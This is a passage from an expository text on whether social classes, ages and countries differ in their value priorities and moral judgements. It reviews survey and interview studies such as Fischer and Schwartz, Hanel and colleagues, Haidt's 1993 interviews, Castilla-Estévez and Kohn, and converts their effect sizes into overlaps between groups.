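National averages also hide how much people within a country differ. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, examined these differences using three data sets that measured values in different ways. The first covered 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, the second covered 42,359 people in representative samples from 19 European countries, and the third covered 84,887 World Values Survey respondents in 62 countries.

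The usual measure of such differences is the intraclass correlation, the share of variation that lies between countries (*r* in the earlier formula for the reliability of a national average). It is 0 if every country has the same average, and 1 if everyone within a country gives the same answer but countries differ.

Fischer and Schwartz found more consensus than disagreement about value priorities across countries, and rejected strong claims that culture determines values. People nearly everywhere agreed that values connected with autonomy, competence and close relationships were highly important. Only conformity values varied in a way that made them good candidates for measuring culture as a system of shared meanings. After results like these, Schwartz decided to locate culture in institutions.

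Fischer and Schwartz tested and ruled out two explanations that would make the agreement an illusion. The first was that people judge themselves against their neighbours, so that a very obedient person in a very obedient country reports only average obedience. The second was that people in some countries use the rating scale differently.

### Turning a gap into an overlap

Psychologists usually express the difference between two groups as *d*, the gap between their averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals spread around their group's average. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. These labels give little indication of how many people in one group resemble people in the other. *A New Way to Look at the Data* (Hanel, Maio and Manstead, 2018) therefore recommends converting *d* into a measure of how much the two groups overlap.

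Suppose that the scores of graduates and non-graduates on tradition form two bell-shaped curves of equal width, with peaks *d* standard deviations apart. The curves cross halfway between the peaks. The area that lies under both of them consists of two tails: the non-graduates who score below the crossing point, and the graduates who score above it (assuming that non-graduates have the higher average). The crossing point lies *d*/2 from each peak, so each tail contains a share Φ(−*d*/2) of its group, where Φ(*x*) is the proportion of a normal distribution that falls below *x*. Adding the tails gives

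overlap = 2Φ(−*d*/2).

For a small gap of 0.2, Φ(−0.1) is 0.460 and the two distributions overlap by 92 per cent. For a gap of 0.8, which psychologists call large, Φ(−0.4) is 0.345 and the overlap is still 69 per cent. Hanel and colleagues illustrate this overlap with trust in science, which is higher in Yemen than in the United States. The gap is 0.51, and the overlap is 80 per cent.

The overlap between two groups measures how similar their distributions are, not how far apart the people within each group are. An overlap of 80 per cent therefore does not mean that 80 per cent of people agree. If half of each group adored tradition and half despised it, the groups would overlap completely, even though the members of each disagreed sharply.

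It also describes people with middling scores better than those with extreme ones. Only 2.3 per cent of the lower group score more than two standard deviations above that group's average. The share of the higher group above the same score depends heavily on *d*.

| Gap *d* | Overlap | Higher group beyond the mark | Compared with the lower group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96% | 2.9% | 1.3 times as many |
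| 0.2 | 92% | 3.6% | 1.6 times as many |
| 0.5 | 80% | 6.7% | 2.9 times as many |
| 0.8 | 69% | 11.5% | 5.1 times as many |

If only people this devoted to tradition write to the council about the old square, two groups of equal size with a gap of 0.5 will send letters in a ratio of nearly three to one. The letters will make the groups seem far apart to a councillor, even though visits to randomly chosen homes would suggest they are much alike. The exact ratios assume normal distributions, but answers on a six-point scale are only approximately normal. Hanel and colleagues checked the overlaps, though not the tails, with a second measure that doesn't assume normality. The two measures differed by only about two percentage points on average.

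### Education, income, age and country

Hanel and colleagues applied the measure to 86,272 people in 60 countries, using the sixth round of the World Values Survey. They compared each group with every other group of the same kind on each of 22 variables. Ten of these were Schwartz's values, and the rest included trust in other people, attitudes to science, political position and moral attitudes.

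| Groups | Average overlap | Lowest overlap of any pair | Where the lowest occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine levels of education | 96% | 74% | Attitudes to matters such as abortion and homosexuality |
| Ten levels of income | 96% | 79% | Political position from left to right |
| Ten age groups | 96% | 65% | The value of stimulation |
| Sixty countries | 84% | 6% | Attitudes to matters such as abortion and homosexuality |

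Groups with different levels of education or income overlapped least in their judgements of particular acts and in their politics, which are more concrete than basic values such as benevolence.

The same data allow a rough estimate of how much of the variation lies between groups. If the group averages follow a normal curve, the typical gap between two of them is about 1.13 times their standard deviation. The average gap between countries in Hanel and colleagues' data was 0.39, which implies that countries account for about 11 per cent of the variation in people's answers. The average overlap of 96 per cent between levels of education corresponds to a gap of only 0.10, which implies that education accounts for less than 1 per cent.

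Averaging differences across pairs of groups and across variables makes the groups look more alike, so a small average doesn't show that a theory of class values has almost nothing to explain. Ten age groups form 45 pairs, most of which are not far apart. If each group differed from the next by one equal step, the oldest and youngest would be nine steps apart, but the average pair would be fewer than four apart. Averaging over 22 variables then mixes the few on which groups differ with the many on which they don't.

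Generations differ considerably in how much they value stimulation. On a scale from 1 ("very much like me") to 6 ("not like me at ..."), people born after 1990 rated a description of an adventurous person 3.02 on average, while people born in 1946 or earlier rated it 4.36. The two groups overlap by 65 per cent, equivalent to a gap of about 0.9 standard deviations. Hanel and colleagues could not tell whether people lose their taste for adventure as they age or the older generation always had less of it.

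Hanel and colleagues also set a high bar for calling two groups "more different than similar". The groups' scores must overlap by less than 50 per cent, and their medians must be more than half the scale apart. Only 274 of 41,821 comparisons met both conditions, and all of them were between countries. But overlap falls below 50 per cent only when *d* exceeds 1.35, at which point the average member of one group outscores 91 per cent of the other. Even if all their figures are accepted, a gap half as large could still matter a great deal in an election.

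Their data have two further limits as evidence about strata. The comparisons of education pool people from all 60 countries, so the bottom level combines Swedes and Rwandans who left school early. The 96 per cent overlap therefore does not describe the strata of any one society, where the gaps could be larger or smaller. The survey also measured each value with a single portrait, and a single answer contains a good deal of random error. This error widens the spread of scores without moving the averages, which shrinks *d*. If half the variation in answers to a portrait were noise, a true gap of 0.5 would appear as 0.35, and the overlap would rise from 80 to 86 per cent. Correcting either problem is unlikely to show that the strata are opposed. Hanel and colleagues also found similar results in a separate set of 54,082 people in 29 European countries.

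Groups that people join because of their convictions differ far more. Using earlier data on 4,128 conservatives and 21,933 liberals, mostly American, Hanel and colleagues estimated that the two groups overlapped by 67 per cent in their concern about harm to others but by only 37 per cent in their concern about purity. A person's political label is evidently a much better guide to what they care about than their schooling.

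### Gaps between occupations and ages

Casanova's *Human Values* (2025) followed 13 European Union countries through the European Social Survey from 2002 to 2018. Loyalty to friends stayed at or near the top, and wealth and adventure stayed at the bottom. People also agreed most about the portraits they rated highest. The standard deviation was 0.87 for loyalty to friends, but between 1.42 and 1.44 for following tradition, doing as one is told and seeking adventure. Part of this agreement is mechanical, because ratings can't vary much when nearly everyone chooses one of the two most positive answers. Still, the three contested portraits all belong to the dimension from openness to conservation, so one would look there for differences between groups.

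Casanova concludes that social class is related to more values than age is, based on data from one country in one year (Portugal, 2018). Answers to 16 of the 21 portraits varied significantly with age, 16 with education, and 15 with occupational category. The total for class is 19 because Casanova counts a portrait if it is related to either education or occupation, which gives class two chances to show a difference and age only one.

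The strength of the links gives a more mixed picture. Casanova measured it with Cramér's *V*, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. The strongest links were with age, at 0.22 for adventure and 0.21 for fun. The highest for education was 0.15, for tradition. Occupation was more strongly linked than age to two of the most widely endorsed portraits. For loyalty to friends, the 0.14 for occupation compares with 0.10 for age, and for helping people, occupation reached 0.13 while age made no significant difference. Neither age nor class was significantly related to wanting safe surroundings or a strong state.

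All of these links are weak, and some are barely distinguishable from chance. In a sample of a thousand people, seven occupational categories and six possible answers would produce a *V* of about 0.08 even if occupation and values were unrelated. This chance figure falls as samples grow, and would be about 0.03 for 13 countries and thirteen thousand people. Casanova finds that loyalty to friends is linked more strongly to occupation in Portugal (0.14) than to country across the 13 nations (0.12), but chance inflates the occupation figure more.

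Casanova also looked at people who skipped the questions about values, whom most researchers drop. Only 3.8 per cent did so on average across the 38 countries in the survey, but in the 13 countries they were disproportionately people with the least schooling, farmers, and agricultural and industrial workers. Values surveys therefore miss some of the most excluded members of the bottom stratum, and nobody knows how their answers would have changed its average.

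A larger study, *Social Position and Personal Versus Social Focus* (Cisłak, Wójcik and Białobrzeska, 2022), compared managers with other workers. It used answers to the 2012 European Social Survey from 48,105 people in 29 countries, including 3,359 managers. Managers gave more weight to self-enhancement and openness to change, and less to self-transcendence and conservation. They also placed themselves higher on a ladder from the bottom to the top of society, although professionals such as doctors and teachers placed themselves about as high.

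Most of the effects are fairly small, as Cisłak and colleagues say, but those for conservation are larger. Adding together the effects in their statistical model puts cleaners and helpers about 0.31 points above managers on conservation, and skilled farm, forestry and fishery workers about 0.37 points above. These gaps are about 0.5 and 0.6 standard deviations (one standard deviation was 0.61 points), so the two groups' scores overlap with managers' by about 80 and 76 per cent. Technicians' scores overlap with managers' by about 94 per cent. But occupation and perceived status together explained only 6 per cent of the variation in conservation and 1 per cent of the variation in self-enhancement. The survey can't show whether managing people changes what a person values or whether ambitious people become managers.

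### Sorting people by their whole profile

Comparing averages can miss differences in how values combine. Two strata could have the same average scores on tradition and benevolence even if traditional people were kind in only one of them. In *Within and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe*, Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt looked for such combinations in the answers of 61,299 people from 33 European countries, most of whom took part in the European Social Survey of 2008–09.

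Magun and colleagues used latent class analysis, which assumes that each person belongs to one of several hidden types and that each type has its own typical answers to the 21 portraits. A computer searches for the type sizes and typical answers that would make the observed data most probable. Researchers begin with few types and add more until another one no longer improves the fit. Magun and colleagues stopped at six. They numbered the types, and the names below are descriptive.

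| Type | Share of Europeans | Openness or conservation | Self-transcendence or self-enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open altruists | 10% | Openness, moderately | Self-transcendence, strongly |
| Traditional altruists | 9% | Conservation, very strongly | Self-transcendence, strongly |
| Balanced altruists | 15% | Conservation, slightly | Self-transcendence, very strongly |
| Moderate traditionalists | 23% | Conservation, moderately | Self-transcendence, moderately |
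| Self-enhancers | 5% | Openness, moderately | Self-enhancement, slightly |
| People with few preferences | 38% | Neither | Self-transcendence, barely |

Only one group of Europeans, the self-enhancers (5%), puts power and achievement ahead of other people's welfare on average. So the top and bottom of Schwartz and Bardi's order still hold when researchers look at people's whole value profiles. People differ much more in whether they favour openness or conservation.

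Every type occurs in every country, but in very different proportions. Balanced altruists make up 36 per cent of the French and 4 per cent of Russians. Age also had a strong effect. Among people alike in country, sex, schooling and family background, Magun and colleagues found that those over 70 were 24 percentage points more likely to be traditional altruists than those aged 15 to 20. Education made less difference. People with a university or college education were 12 points less likely to be traditional altruists than those with no more than primary schooling, and 5 points more likely to be open altruists. Country, age, education and the other background facts together explained at most 16 per cent of the variation in the probability of belonging to any type.

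This comes close to the check that Schwartz's comparison of a society to a test seemed to call for, which was whether people form clusters or scatter around one average. They do form clusters, but the clusters appear in every country and don't correspond to strata. Latent class analysis can divide a continuous spread of people into types, much as a tailor divides customers into sizes. A good fit with six types therefore doesn't prove that there are gaps between them, and it would be a mistake to treat them as six cultures.

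The biggest difficulty is the 38 per cent with few preferences, who gave similar ratings to everything. They finished the main questionnaire in 63 minutes on average, against 73 for the traditional altruists, and were more often young, male, educated and urban. Magun and colleagues suspect that many of them were saving effort. If so, their answers make every measured difference between groups smaller than the real one. But someone who truly thinks that security, fun and equality matter about equally would give the same answers. Magun and colleagues also point out that even these respondents rated some values higher than others, so their answers still contain some information about their priorities.

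### What people think their neighbours value

How divided a society looks depends partly on how researchers graph the data. Hanel, Maio and Manstead showed 291 people simulated results for two groups whose averages differed by 0.5 standard deviations, which means the groups overlapped by 80 per cent. People who saw two overlapping curves judged the groups 78 per cent similar on average, while those who saw bars for the two averages judged them 65 per cent similar.

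Bars mislead more when the vertical axis starts well above the bottom of the scale, because a slight difference in averages then looks large. In another of the experiments, 54 high-school students saw real data on the values of British and Polish people, which overlap by 88 per cent on average. Students who saw such bars rated the similarity of the two nations' values at 31 out of 100. Those who saw all ten values on a single web-shaped chart rated it at 70, and also thought that the two peoples would get along better. The sample was small, but an experiment on 251 British adults had similar results. Shortened axes are common. In one leading psychology journal, Hanel, Maio and Manstead counted 41 articles from 2017 with shortened axes and 18 with full ones.

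People also misjudge each other's values when they haven't been shown a graph. Hanel, Wolfradt and colleagues (2018), in *The Perception of Family, City, and Country Values is often Biased*, asked 1,184 residents of Greater Manchester to rate the 21 portraits twice, first for themselves and then for a typical person living there. The researchers treated the sample as representative of the area, so the average self-rating shows what a typical resident reports, and the average of the second ratings shows what residents imagine a typical resident would report.

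Manchester residents rated benevolence highest for themselves, universalism second and power last. They thought the typical resident put hedonism first, although it came seventh in their own list. In this imagined list, universalism came seventh, just ahead of power, and conformity came last. Residents most underestimated how much others value universalism, by 0.80 standard deviations, and most overestimated how much they value power, by 0.61. The gap for universalism is larger than any of the gaps between managers and other workers. The averages that Hanel and colleagues report give a correlation of about 0.22 between residents' own values and the imagined ones. This is much weaker than the lowest correlation between any of Schwartz and Bardi's 13 nations and the common order, which was 0.80.

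Some of this could be guesswork. People who don't know what others value may choose answers near the middle, which would pull down the important values and push up the unimportant ones. But guessing would not move hedonism from below the middle of the list to the top, or conformity from the middle to the bottom. Self-flattery is harder to rule out, since residents may have exaggerated their own kindness and judged their neighbours correctly. Schwartz and Bardi cite evidence from Finland and Israel that people who like to present themselves well do not rate values as more important, which makes self-flattery less likely but does not rule it out.

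The error was similar in all ten boroughs and, with small exceptions among the youngest adults, at every age. Hanel and colleagues found the same tendency in 210 German students, who thought their compatriots cared far more about power than they did (4.94 against 2.94 on a six-point scale) but rated their families almost the same as themselves. The tendency was milder in two groups of Brazilians. Those at home thought a typical Brazilian cared more about success and prestige than they did, and those who had lived abroad thought the same of people in their host country. The researchers did not ask about particular strata in any of the four studies, so the results don't show whether graduates misjudge manual workers more than they misjudge other graduates.

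People who misjudge their neighbours' values can mistake a disagreement over weights for a disagreement over values. Group B's members put benevolence first, as group A's do, and would have voted for the hostel if it had reduced their security somewhat less. But when they vote for patrols in the town square, members of A who believe that most people care little for others' welfare will take the vote as proof.

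## Do social classes judge different things to be wrong?

Two neighbours can value tradition equally and still disagree about whether breaking with it is wrong. People with different levels of education differ more over particular acts than over basic values, so judgements of acts are a good place to look for class differences. Studies of these judgements conflict. In interviews in Brazil and the United States around 1990, adults' judgements differed far more by class than by nationality. In December 2025, a psychologist who pooled dozens of questionnaire studies reported almost no link between class and moral concerns.

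### Kinds of moral concern

The questionnaire studies use Moral Foundations Theory, which the American psychologist Jonathan Haidt developed with others. According to this theory, people judge right and wrong by quick intuition and reason mostly afterwards, to defend that judgment. Everyone is born with a rough version of these intuitions, which culture then revises.

The theory began with five foundations, or kinds of moral concern. Care is concern about suffering, and fairness is concern about cheating and unjust treatment. Loyalty means standing by one's group, and authority means respecting rank and role. Purity is the sense that some things, such as the body or a national flag, are sacred and can be degraded. Researchers later added liberty, which is concern about oppression. They call care and fairness "individualizing" because they protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and purity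 "binding" because they hold groups together. A clerk who tells a newspaper about her employer's tax fraud may look fair to one colleague and disloyal to another, even if both value fairness and loyalty.

The standard questionnaire has 30 items. For half of them, respondents rate how relevant a consideration is when they decide whether something is wrong. *The Moral Foundations of Vaccine Passports* describes one such consideration as whether someone acted unfairly. Italian students in *The Moral Foundations of Desired Cultural Tightness* rated another, whether someone showed a lack of respect for authority. For the other half, respondents agree or disagree with statements, for example that it is wrong for rich children to inherit a lot of money while poor children inherit nothing.

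### Harmless acts in three cities

Haidt had studied class differences before he had the theory. In *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (1993), Haidt, Koller and Dias asked whether people condemn acts that hurt nobody. The psychologist Elliot Turiel had argued that people in every culture treat harm, rights and justice as moral matters, and regard other rules, such as those about school uniforms, as local conventions. The cultural psychologist Richard Shweder thought that many cultures also treat duty and purity as moral matters.

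The researchers interviewed 360 people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, Porto Alegre in the prosperous south and Recife in the poor northeast. In each city they chose 30 each of richer adults, poorer adults, richer children and poorer children. Everyone heard short stories about offensive acts. In one, a woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans her bathroom with the pieces. In others, a son breaks a promise to his dying mother to visit her grave every week, a family eats its dog after a car has killed it, and a brother and sister kiss passionately in secret. Adults also heard about a man who has sex with a dead chicken before he cooks and eats it.

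After each story, interviewers asked whether the act hurt anyone and whether seeing it would bother the listener. They also asked whether the person should be "stopped or punished in any way", and whether it would be all right for a foreign country to have this custom. Haidt and colleagues counted listeners as moralizing an act if they wanted the person stopped or punished and thought the act was wrong in every country.

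In Philadelphia, 80 per cent of the poorer adults wanted someone to stop or punish the family that ate its dog, compared with 10 per cent of the richer ones. The figures in the table are averages across the harmless stories and the three cities. The last two columns give gaps in percentage points.

| | Poorer | Richer | Gap between classes | Gap between Brazil and the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who would stop or punish the act | 61% | 29% | 32 | 6 |
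| Adults who think it wrong in every country | 66% | 23% | 43 | 9 |
| Children who would stop or punish the act | 75% | 54% | 21 | 19 |
| Children who think it wrong in every country | 84% | 55% | 29 | 31 |

Haidt and colleagues concluded that the class difference was in most cases larger than the differences among the cities. Haidt later went further on his homepage, writing that variation by social class was "much greater" than variation between Brazil and the United States. That is true of the adults, but among children aged ten to twelve, class and country mattered about equally, mainly because children of both classes in Recife condemned nearly everything. The comparison for children is also slightly uneven because the Philadelphia Board of Education would not let interviewers read the kissing story in its public schools. The poorer children there instead heard a story about a boy who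 makes himself sick so he can eat more sweets.

The poorer adults did not see significantly more harm in the acts. The class gaps among adults grew slightly, to 33 and 48 points, when Haidt and colleagues counted only the answers of people who had called an act harmless but said it would bother them.

The richer adults may also have been reluctant to criticise foreign customs of any kind. Some evidence for this comes from a story interviewers told everyone, about a girl who pushes a boy off a swing and hurts him. Only 59 per cent of the richer adults thought this wrong in every country, compared with 86 per cent of the poorer ones, but about nine in ten adults of both classes wanted someone to stop or punish the girl. The 43-point gap in the table therefore probably overstates the moral disagreement, while the 32-point gap is harder to attribute to general tolerance.

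The classes also gave different reasons for their verdicts. Richer adults in Philadelphia cited harm, rights or free choice 59 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for poorer adults, who more often mentioned duty or respect, or just restated the rule. Both classes took harm seriously, but the poorer adults were more willing to condemn an act that was only disrespectful or disgusting.

All the richer adults were students at the researchers' own universities, so the gap may be due as much to student life as to class. In Philadelphia, the interviewers found the poorer adults outside a McDonald's. Every richer participant there was white and every poorer one was Black. Race can't explain the results in Porto Alegre, where every participant was white. The gaps between richer and poorer adults there were 23 and 35 points, the smallest of the three cities but still large.

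### Different ladders

Castilla-Estévez (2025), in *An explanation of social conflict?*, expected lower-class people to score higher on the binding foundations. He pooled correlations between the foundations and three measures of class: education (285,461 people), income (23,889) and subjective status, or where people think they rank relative to others (81,327). A positive correlation means higher-class people care more about that foundation.

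| | Education | Income | Subjective status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.01 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Fairness | 0.02 | −0.07 | −0.05 |
| Loyalty | −0.08 | 0.02 (n.s.) | 0.05 |
| Authority | −0.09 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Purity | −0.08 | 0.00 (n.s.) | 0.01 (n.s.) |

The results marked "n.s." are not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the others are tiny. The correlation of −0.09 predicts that two people whose education differs by two standard deviations will differ by 0.18 standard deviations in their concern for authority. Two groups whose averages differ by that much overlap by 93 per cent, by the formula used earlier for values. Castilla-Estévez concludes that people's position in the social hierarchy has no relevant effect on their morality.

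He also writes that no correlation reaches 0.1 in absolute value, but his results include one of −0.147 between education and liberty. It comes from two samples totaling 661 people, and its confidence interval includes zero, so it may be due to chance. A negative correlation is surprising because the Philadelphia students appealed to free choice more than anyone else. However, the liberty items cover both freedom from government and freedom to live as one likes, and educated people may feel differently about the two.

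Some of the correlations change sign depending on how class is measured. People with more education care slightly less about authority, while people with more income or higher subjective status care slightly more. A surgeon's education predicts less concern for authority than a cleaner's, but her income predicts more, so the two differences partly cancel. They add up when someone is high on one measure and low on the other. If a badly paid librarian has two degrees and a builder left school at sixteen but owns a thriving firm, both education and income predict that the builder cares more about authority. A researcher who averages education and income into a single class score can miss this difference, because the librarian and the builder may get the same score.

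Education and income also partly hide each other's links with authority, because educated people tend to earn more. If education and income correlate at 0.35, the link between education and authority would strengthen from −0.09 to about −0.11 among people with the same income. The link between income and authority would rise from 0.03 to about 0.07 among people with the same education. These links are still weak, but they run in opposite directions, so even in this data there is no single answer to whether class affects morality.

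### Why the interviews and the questionnaires disagree

Richer and poorer adults differed by about 1.1 standard deviations on both main questions, based on the test statistics that Haidt and colleagues report. This is about six times the difference of 0.18 in the example about education.

One possible reason is that the questionnaires reached few people from the lowest classes. Most of Castilla-Estévez's participants were lower-middle to upper-middle class. Iurino and Saucier (2018), in *Testing Measurement Invariance of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire Across 27 Countries*, note that the average participant in a key study behind the questionnaire had education beyond a college degree. Correlations shrink when a sample leaves out the extremes. If education varied twice as much in the population as in the samples, the standard correction would raise the correlation with authority from −0.09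 to about −0.18. The two people in the example would then differ by 0.36 standard deviations, which is still only a third of the gap in the interviews.

Many participants were also volunteers on YourMorals, a website where the theory's developers and their collaborators collect answers. Castilla-Estévez's model implies a correlation between education and authority of about −0.14 in samples from elsewhere that used the standard questionnaire, compared with −0.06 on the website, so the pooled data probably understate this link somewhat. The questionnaire may also work poorly for the people whose answers are most needed. Castilla-Estévez cites research in which the questionnaire's items did not group into the five foundations as expected in Black samples, and the poorer Philadelphians whom Haidt and colleagues interviewed were all Black.

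Correlations that run in opposite directions can also cancel out when researchers pool data from different sources. The correlation between income and loyalty was about −0.07 on YourMorals and 0.04 elsewhere, which helps explain the pooled figure of 0.02. Richer Americans cared slightly more about authority than poorer Americans did, but there was no such link outside the United States. Again, the separate correlations are larger than the pooled ones but still small.

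Class differences may also have narrowed since 1990, though Castilla-Estévez did not test whether the year of a study mattered. One reason to take the idea seriously is that Zakharin and Bates (2026), in *Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations*, found average purity scores of about 2.2 on a scale from 1 to 5 among British and American adults, with answers bunched near the bottom. If most people in every class give purity a low rating, the classes can't differ much on it. But nobody gave this questionnaire to people in Philadelphia in 1990, so scores may have been just as low then.

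The choice of stories probably matters most. Haidt and colleagues deliberately chose acts that offend people without hurting anyone, where they expected the classes to differ, and they found no class gap in wanting to stop the girl who hurt a boy. A questionnaire covers moral concerns in general. A student and a maid might both rate disrespect as somewhat relevant to right and wrong, yet disagree about the woman who cleaned her bathroom with the flag. If so, both results can be right, since the classes may give similar weight to broad moral concerns but judge offensive but harmless acts differently.

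Researchers could test this by giving people from every class both the questionnaire and a set of stories. The stories used in *High economic inequality is linked to greater moralization* would be suitable. People in 41 places judged how wrong various acts were, and the acts covered all six foundations, including harm, unfairness and disrespect. Including such a range of acts would also show whether the class gap is limited to harmless offences.

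### How much morality matters to people who feel poor

People of different classes could agree about what is wrong but differ in how much being moral matters to them. *Subjective socioeconomic status and income inequality are associated with self-reported morality* (Elbæk, Mitkidis and colleagues, 2023) examined this using survey answers from 50,396 people in 67 countries. Respondents placed themselves on an 11-step ladder, from people with the least money and education and the worst jobs to people with the most money and education and the best jobs. Those who felt poor reported caring more about morality, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

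People one standard deviation lower on the ladder scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on moral identity, which is how central being moral is to a person's sense of self. They also gave slightly more weight to cooperative acts such as helping relatives and returning favours (0.07), and said they would donate slightly more of a day's typical income to charity (0.08). The range of beings they thought deserved moral concern barely varied with status. Moral identity and intended giving were each higher among people lower on the ladder in 58 of the 67 countries.

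These results concern how closely people adhere to moral values more than how they rank them. They fit Castilla-Estévez's finding that people with higher subjective status score slightly lower on care and fairness, but they do not show that poorer people rank care higher. A habit of agreeing with survey items could raise poorer people's scores for moral identity, but it is a less natural explanation for the donations, where people named a sum of money. The donations were hypothetical, so people may have overstated their generosity, though Elbæk and colleagues cite evidence that stated intentions to donate closely track real donations.

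Country mattered more than status in the survey. It accounted for 4 to 12 per cent of the variation in the four measures, while subjective status accounted for about 2 per cent in moral identity and less than 1 per cent in the others. Among the adults Haidt and colleagues interviewed, status mattered more than country. The two studies measured different things, and neither country nor status explained most of the variation in the survey. Even so, the interviews are not enough to show that class generally divides people more than nationality does.

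### The age gap and the class gap

Zakharin and Bates compared people of different ages using a newer questionnaire that splits fairness into equality (people should be treated alike and end up with similar shares) and proportionality (rewards should match contributions). They count proportionality as a binding foundation. In their samples of 1,659 British and about 830 American adults, older people scored higher on the binding foundations. They estimate that 80-year-olds score 0.78 standard deviations higher on average than 18-year-olds, which means the distributions of scores at the two ages overlap by 70 per cent.

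This age gap looks much larger than the class gap, but it compares people 62 years apart, more than four standard deviations of age. Judging by Castilla-Estévez's pooled correlation, two people equally far apart in education would differ by about 0.39 standard deviations in their concern for authority, half the age gap. But the two figures come from different questionnaires. In an earlier meta-analysis of 492,298 people who had taken the older questionnaire, age correlated at only 0.04 with loyalty, 0.06 with authority and 0.07 with purity. The corresponding correlations with education, ignoring sign, are all slightly larger. Studies of single countries vary a good deal. In New Zealand, age correlated with the same three foundations at 0.26 to 0.29. So age may well matter more than education in some countries, but the evidence doesn't show that it does in all of them. Both seem to matter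 more than income.

Older people scored lower than young people on equality and about the same on care, so they did not simply rate everything higher. In the American sample, they scored higher on proportionality. The older questionnaire combines equality and proportionality into one fairness score, so opposite differences can cancel out. This might also happen with class. Castilla-Estévez found that people with higher incomes score slightly lower on fairness (−0.07), but they could care considerably less about equal shares and somewhat more about rewarding effort.

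Zakharin and Bates also found that women scored higher on care and equality, and men on loyalty, authority and proportionality, with no clear difference on purity. The standardized effect of sex on care was about 0.16 in both countries, so sex predicted concern about suffering better than income did.

Uppsala University's *People's moral compass is reflected in general elections* (2026) reports on a 2024 survey that covered age, education and politics in 50 Swedish municipalities. People over fifty leaned towards the binding foundations and people with higher education towards care and fairness, much as in the other studies. The researchers had also expected city dwellers to value care and fairness more than rural people do, but found little difference. The largest gaps were between voters of different parties.

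As with the taste for adventure, these surveys can't separate the effect of ageing from that of generation. People also don't necessarily moralize more as they get older. In the interviews by Haidt and colleagues, children said 69 per cent of the time that the harmless acts would be wrong in every country, compared with 39 per cent for adults in their early twenties, even though the interviewers had first taught the children that some foreign customs are fine.

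## Why would social position change the weight of a value?

Poorer adults in Philadelphia were more willing than students to punish acts that broke a custom, and they more often gave duty or respect as the reason. The American sociologist Melvin Kohn spent nearly fifty years on a theory that could explain such a difference. He thought that people learn from their jobs how much to value independence and obedience, and then teach their children the same. Many later studies have found roughly the relationship he described between class and parents' values. It is much less certain that jobs are the reason, because people in different jobs also differ in schooling, income, neighbours and temperament.

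### From the job to the child

*Class and Conformity* (Kohn, 1969) describes jobs by three conditions: how much thought the work takes, how closely a supervisor watches it, and how much it varies. An electrician who traces faults in old houses decides what to test first and works unsupervised. A packer on a production line repeats one task all day while a foreman watches. Many class schemes put both men in the working class, but Kohn's theory predicts that the electrician will put more weight on self-direction than the packer.

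Kohn and his colleagues called the next step learning generalization. People learn what works in their jobs and apply it elsewhere. The packer does well by following instructions and comes to think of that as good sense, while the electrician learns to trust his own judgement. Each wants his children to have the quality that has served him. The children absorb this emphasis, which suits them to jobs like their father's, and Kohn concluded that the family helps to perpetuate inequality.

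To measure parents' values, Kohn gave them a list of qualities a child might have and asked them to choose the most important or rank them. Middle-class parents were more likely to choose consideration and self-control, and working-class parents were more likely to choose obedience and neatness. Kohn read consideration and self-control as signs of self-direction, because a child needs standards of her own to show them. He read obedience and neatness as signs of conformity to external authority, because adults can set and check the standard for both. The classes differed in emphasis, since mothers in both often chose honesty, and a parent who left obedience off a short list might still have insisted on it at home.

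Kohn's early evidence came from Washington, Turin and a 1964 national survey of more than 3,000 employed American men. He and his collaborators later found the same class difference in Poland and Japan. *The intergenerational reproduction of self-direction at work* (Burger, Mele and colleagues, 2025) reports from Kohn's tables that the three job conditions accounted for 94 per cent of the association between class and the men's intrinsic work values, such as wanting interesting work and a say in how to do it. They accounted for only 57 per cent of the association between class and extrinsic values, such as wanting good pay and security.

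"Accounted for" is meant statistically here. When Kohn compared men whose jobs were equally complex, equally routine and equally closely supervised, the class difference in intrinsic values almost disappeared, so a gap of 10 points would have shrunk to 0.6. We would expect this result if jobs shape values, but also if men who already liked making their own decisions had looked for jobs that let them do so.

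### The same order in seven classes

The best recent evidence that social classes rank values for their children in the same order comes from Britain. *Parental values in the U.K.* (Baker and Barg, 2019) used a national study of children born in 2000–01. When the children were about three, the main parent, nearly always the mother, ranked the three most important of six qualities. The table gives average scores for 4 of the 8 groups, with 3 points for a first choice and none for a quality the parent left out.

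| Highest occupation in the family | Think for self | Help others | Work hard | Obey parents | Be popular | Learn religious values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher managerial or professional | 2.28 | 1.55 | 1.04 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Intermediate, such as clerical | 1.97 | 1.49 | 1.26 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Routine | 1.71 | 1.47 | 1.27 | 1.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| None reported | 1.43 | 1.49 | 1.41 | 1.10 | 0.27 | 0.31 |

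All seven occupational classes ranked the six qualities in the same order. Only families with no occupation to report ranked them differently, putting help for others narrowly first. But higher professionals put independent thinking 1.81 points ahead of obedience, while routine workers put it 0.62 points ahead. A professional mother and a cleaner may both value independent thinking more than obedience in a child, but the cleaner will probably be less willing to give up obedience for it.

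Baker and Barg then compared parents who were alike in other respects, including education, religion, ethnicity and income. The odds that higher professional parents ranked obedience above independent thinking were 0.53 times the odds for routine workers. Education made a larger difference, as the odds for parents with postgraduate degrees were 0.23 times those for parents with the lowest grade of qualification.

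Baker and Barg's model implies that a white mother in her twenties who has a low income and rarely goes to church has about a 33 per cent chance of ranking obedience above independent thinking if her household has routine work and the lowest grade of qualification. The chance would be 20 per cent with a higher professional job but the same qualifications, 10 per cent with a postgraduate degree but routine work, and about 5 per cent with both the degree and the professional job.

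Religion and ethnicity also mattered, and Kohn's account of work does little to explain why. Parents who attended religious services every week had 2.8 times the odds of ranking obedience above independent thinking, compared with those who rarely or never went. Black parents had 3.5 times the odds of white parents. A church or mosque can teach its members directly to value obedience, whatever jobs they have.

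The British figures are a weak test of whether a parent's job shapes their values. Baker and Barg had no measure of how complex or closely supervised anyone's work was, and they assigned each family the class of the higher-ranking parent. A mother who stacks shelves and is married to a surgeon counts as higher professional, although on Kohn's theory her own job should have shaped her answer.

### Schooling before the job

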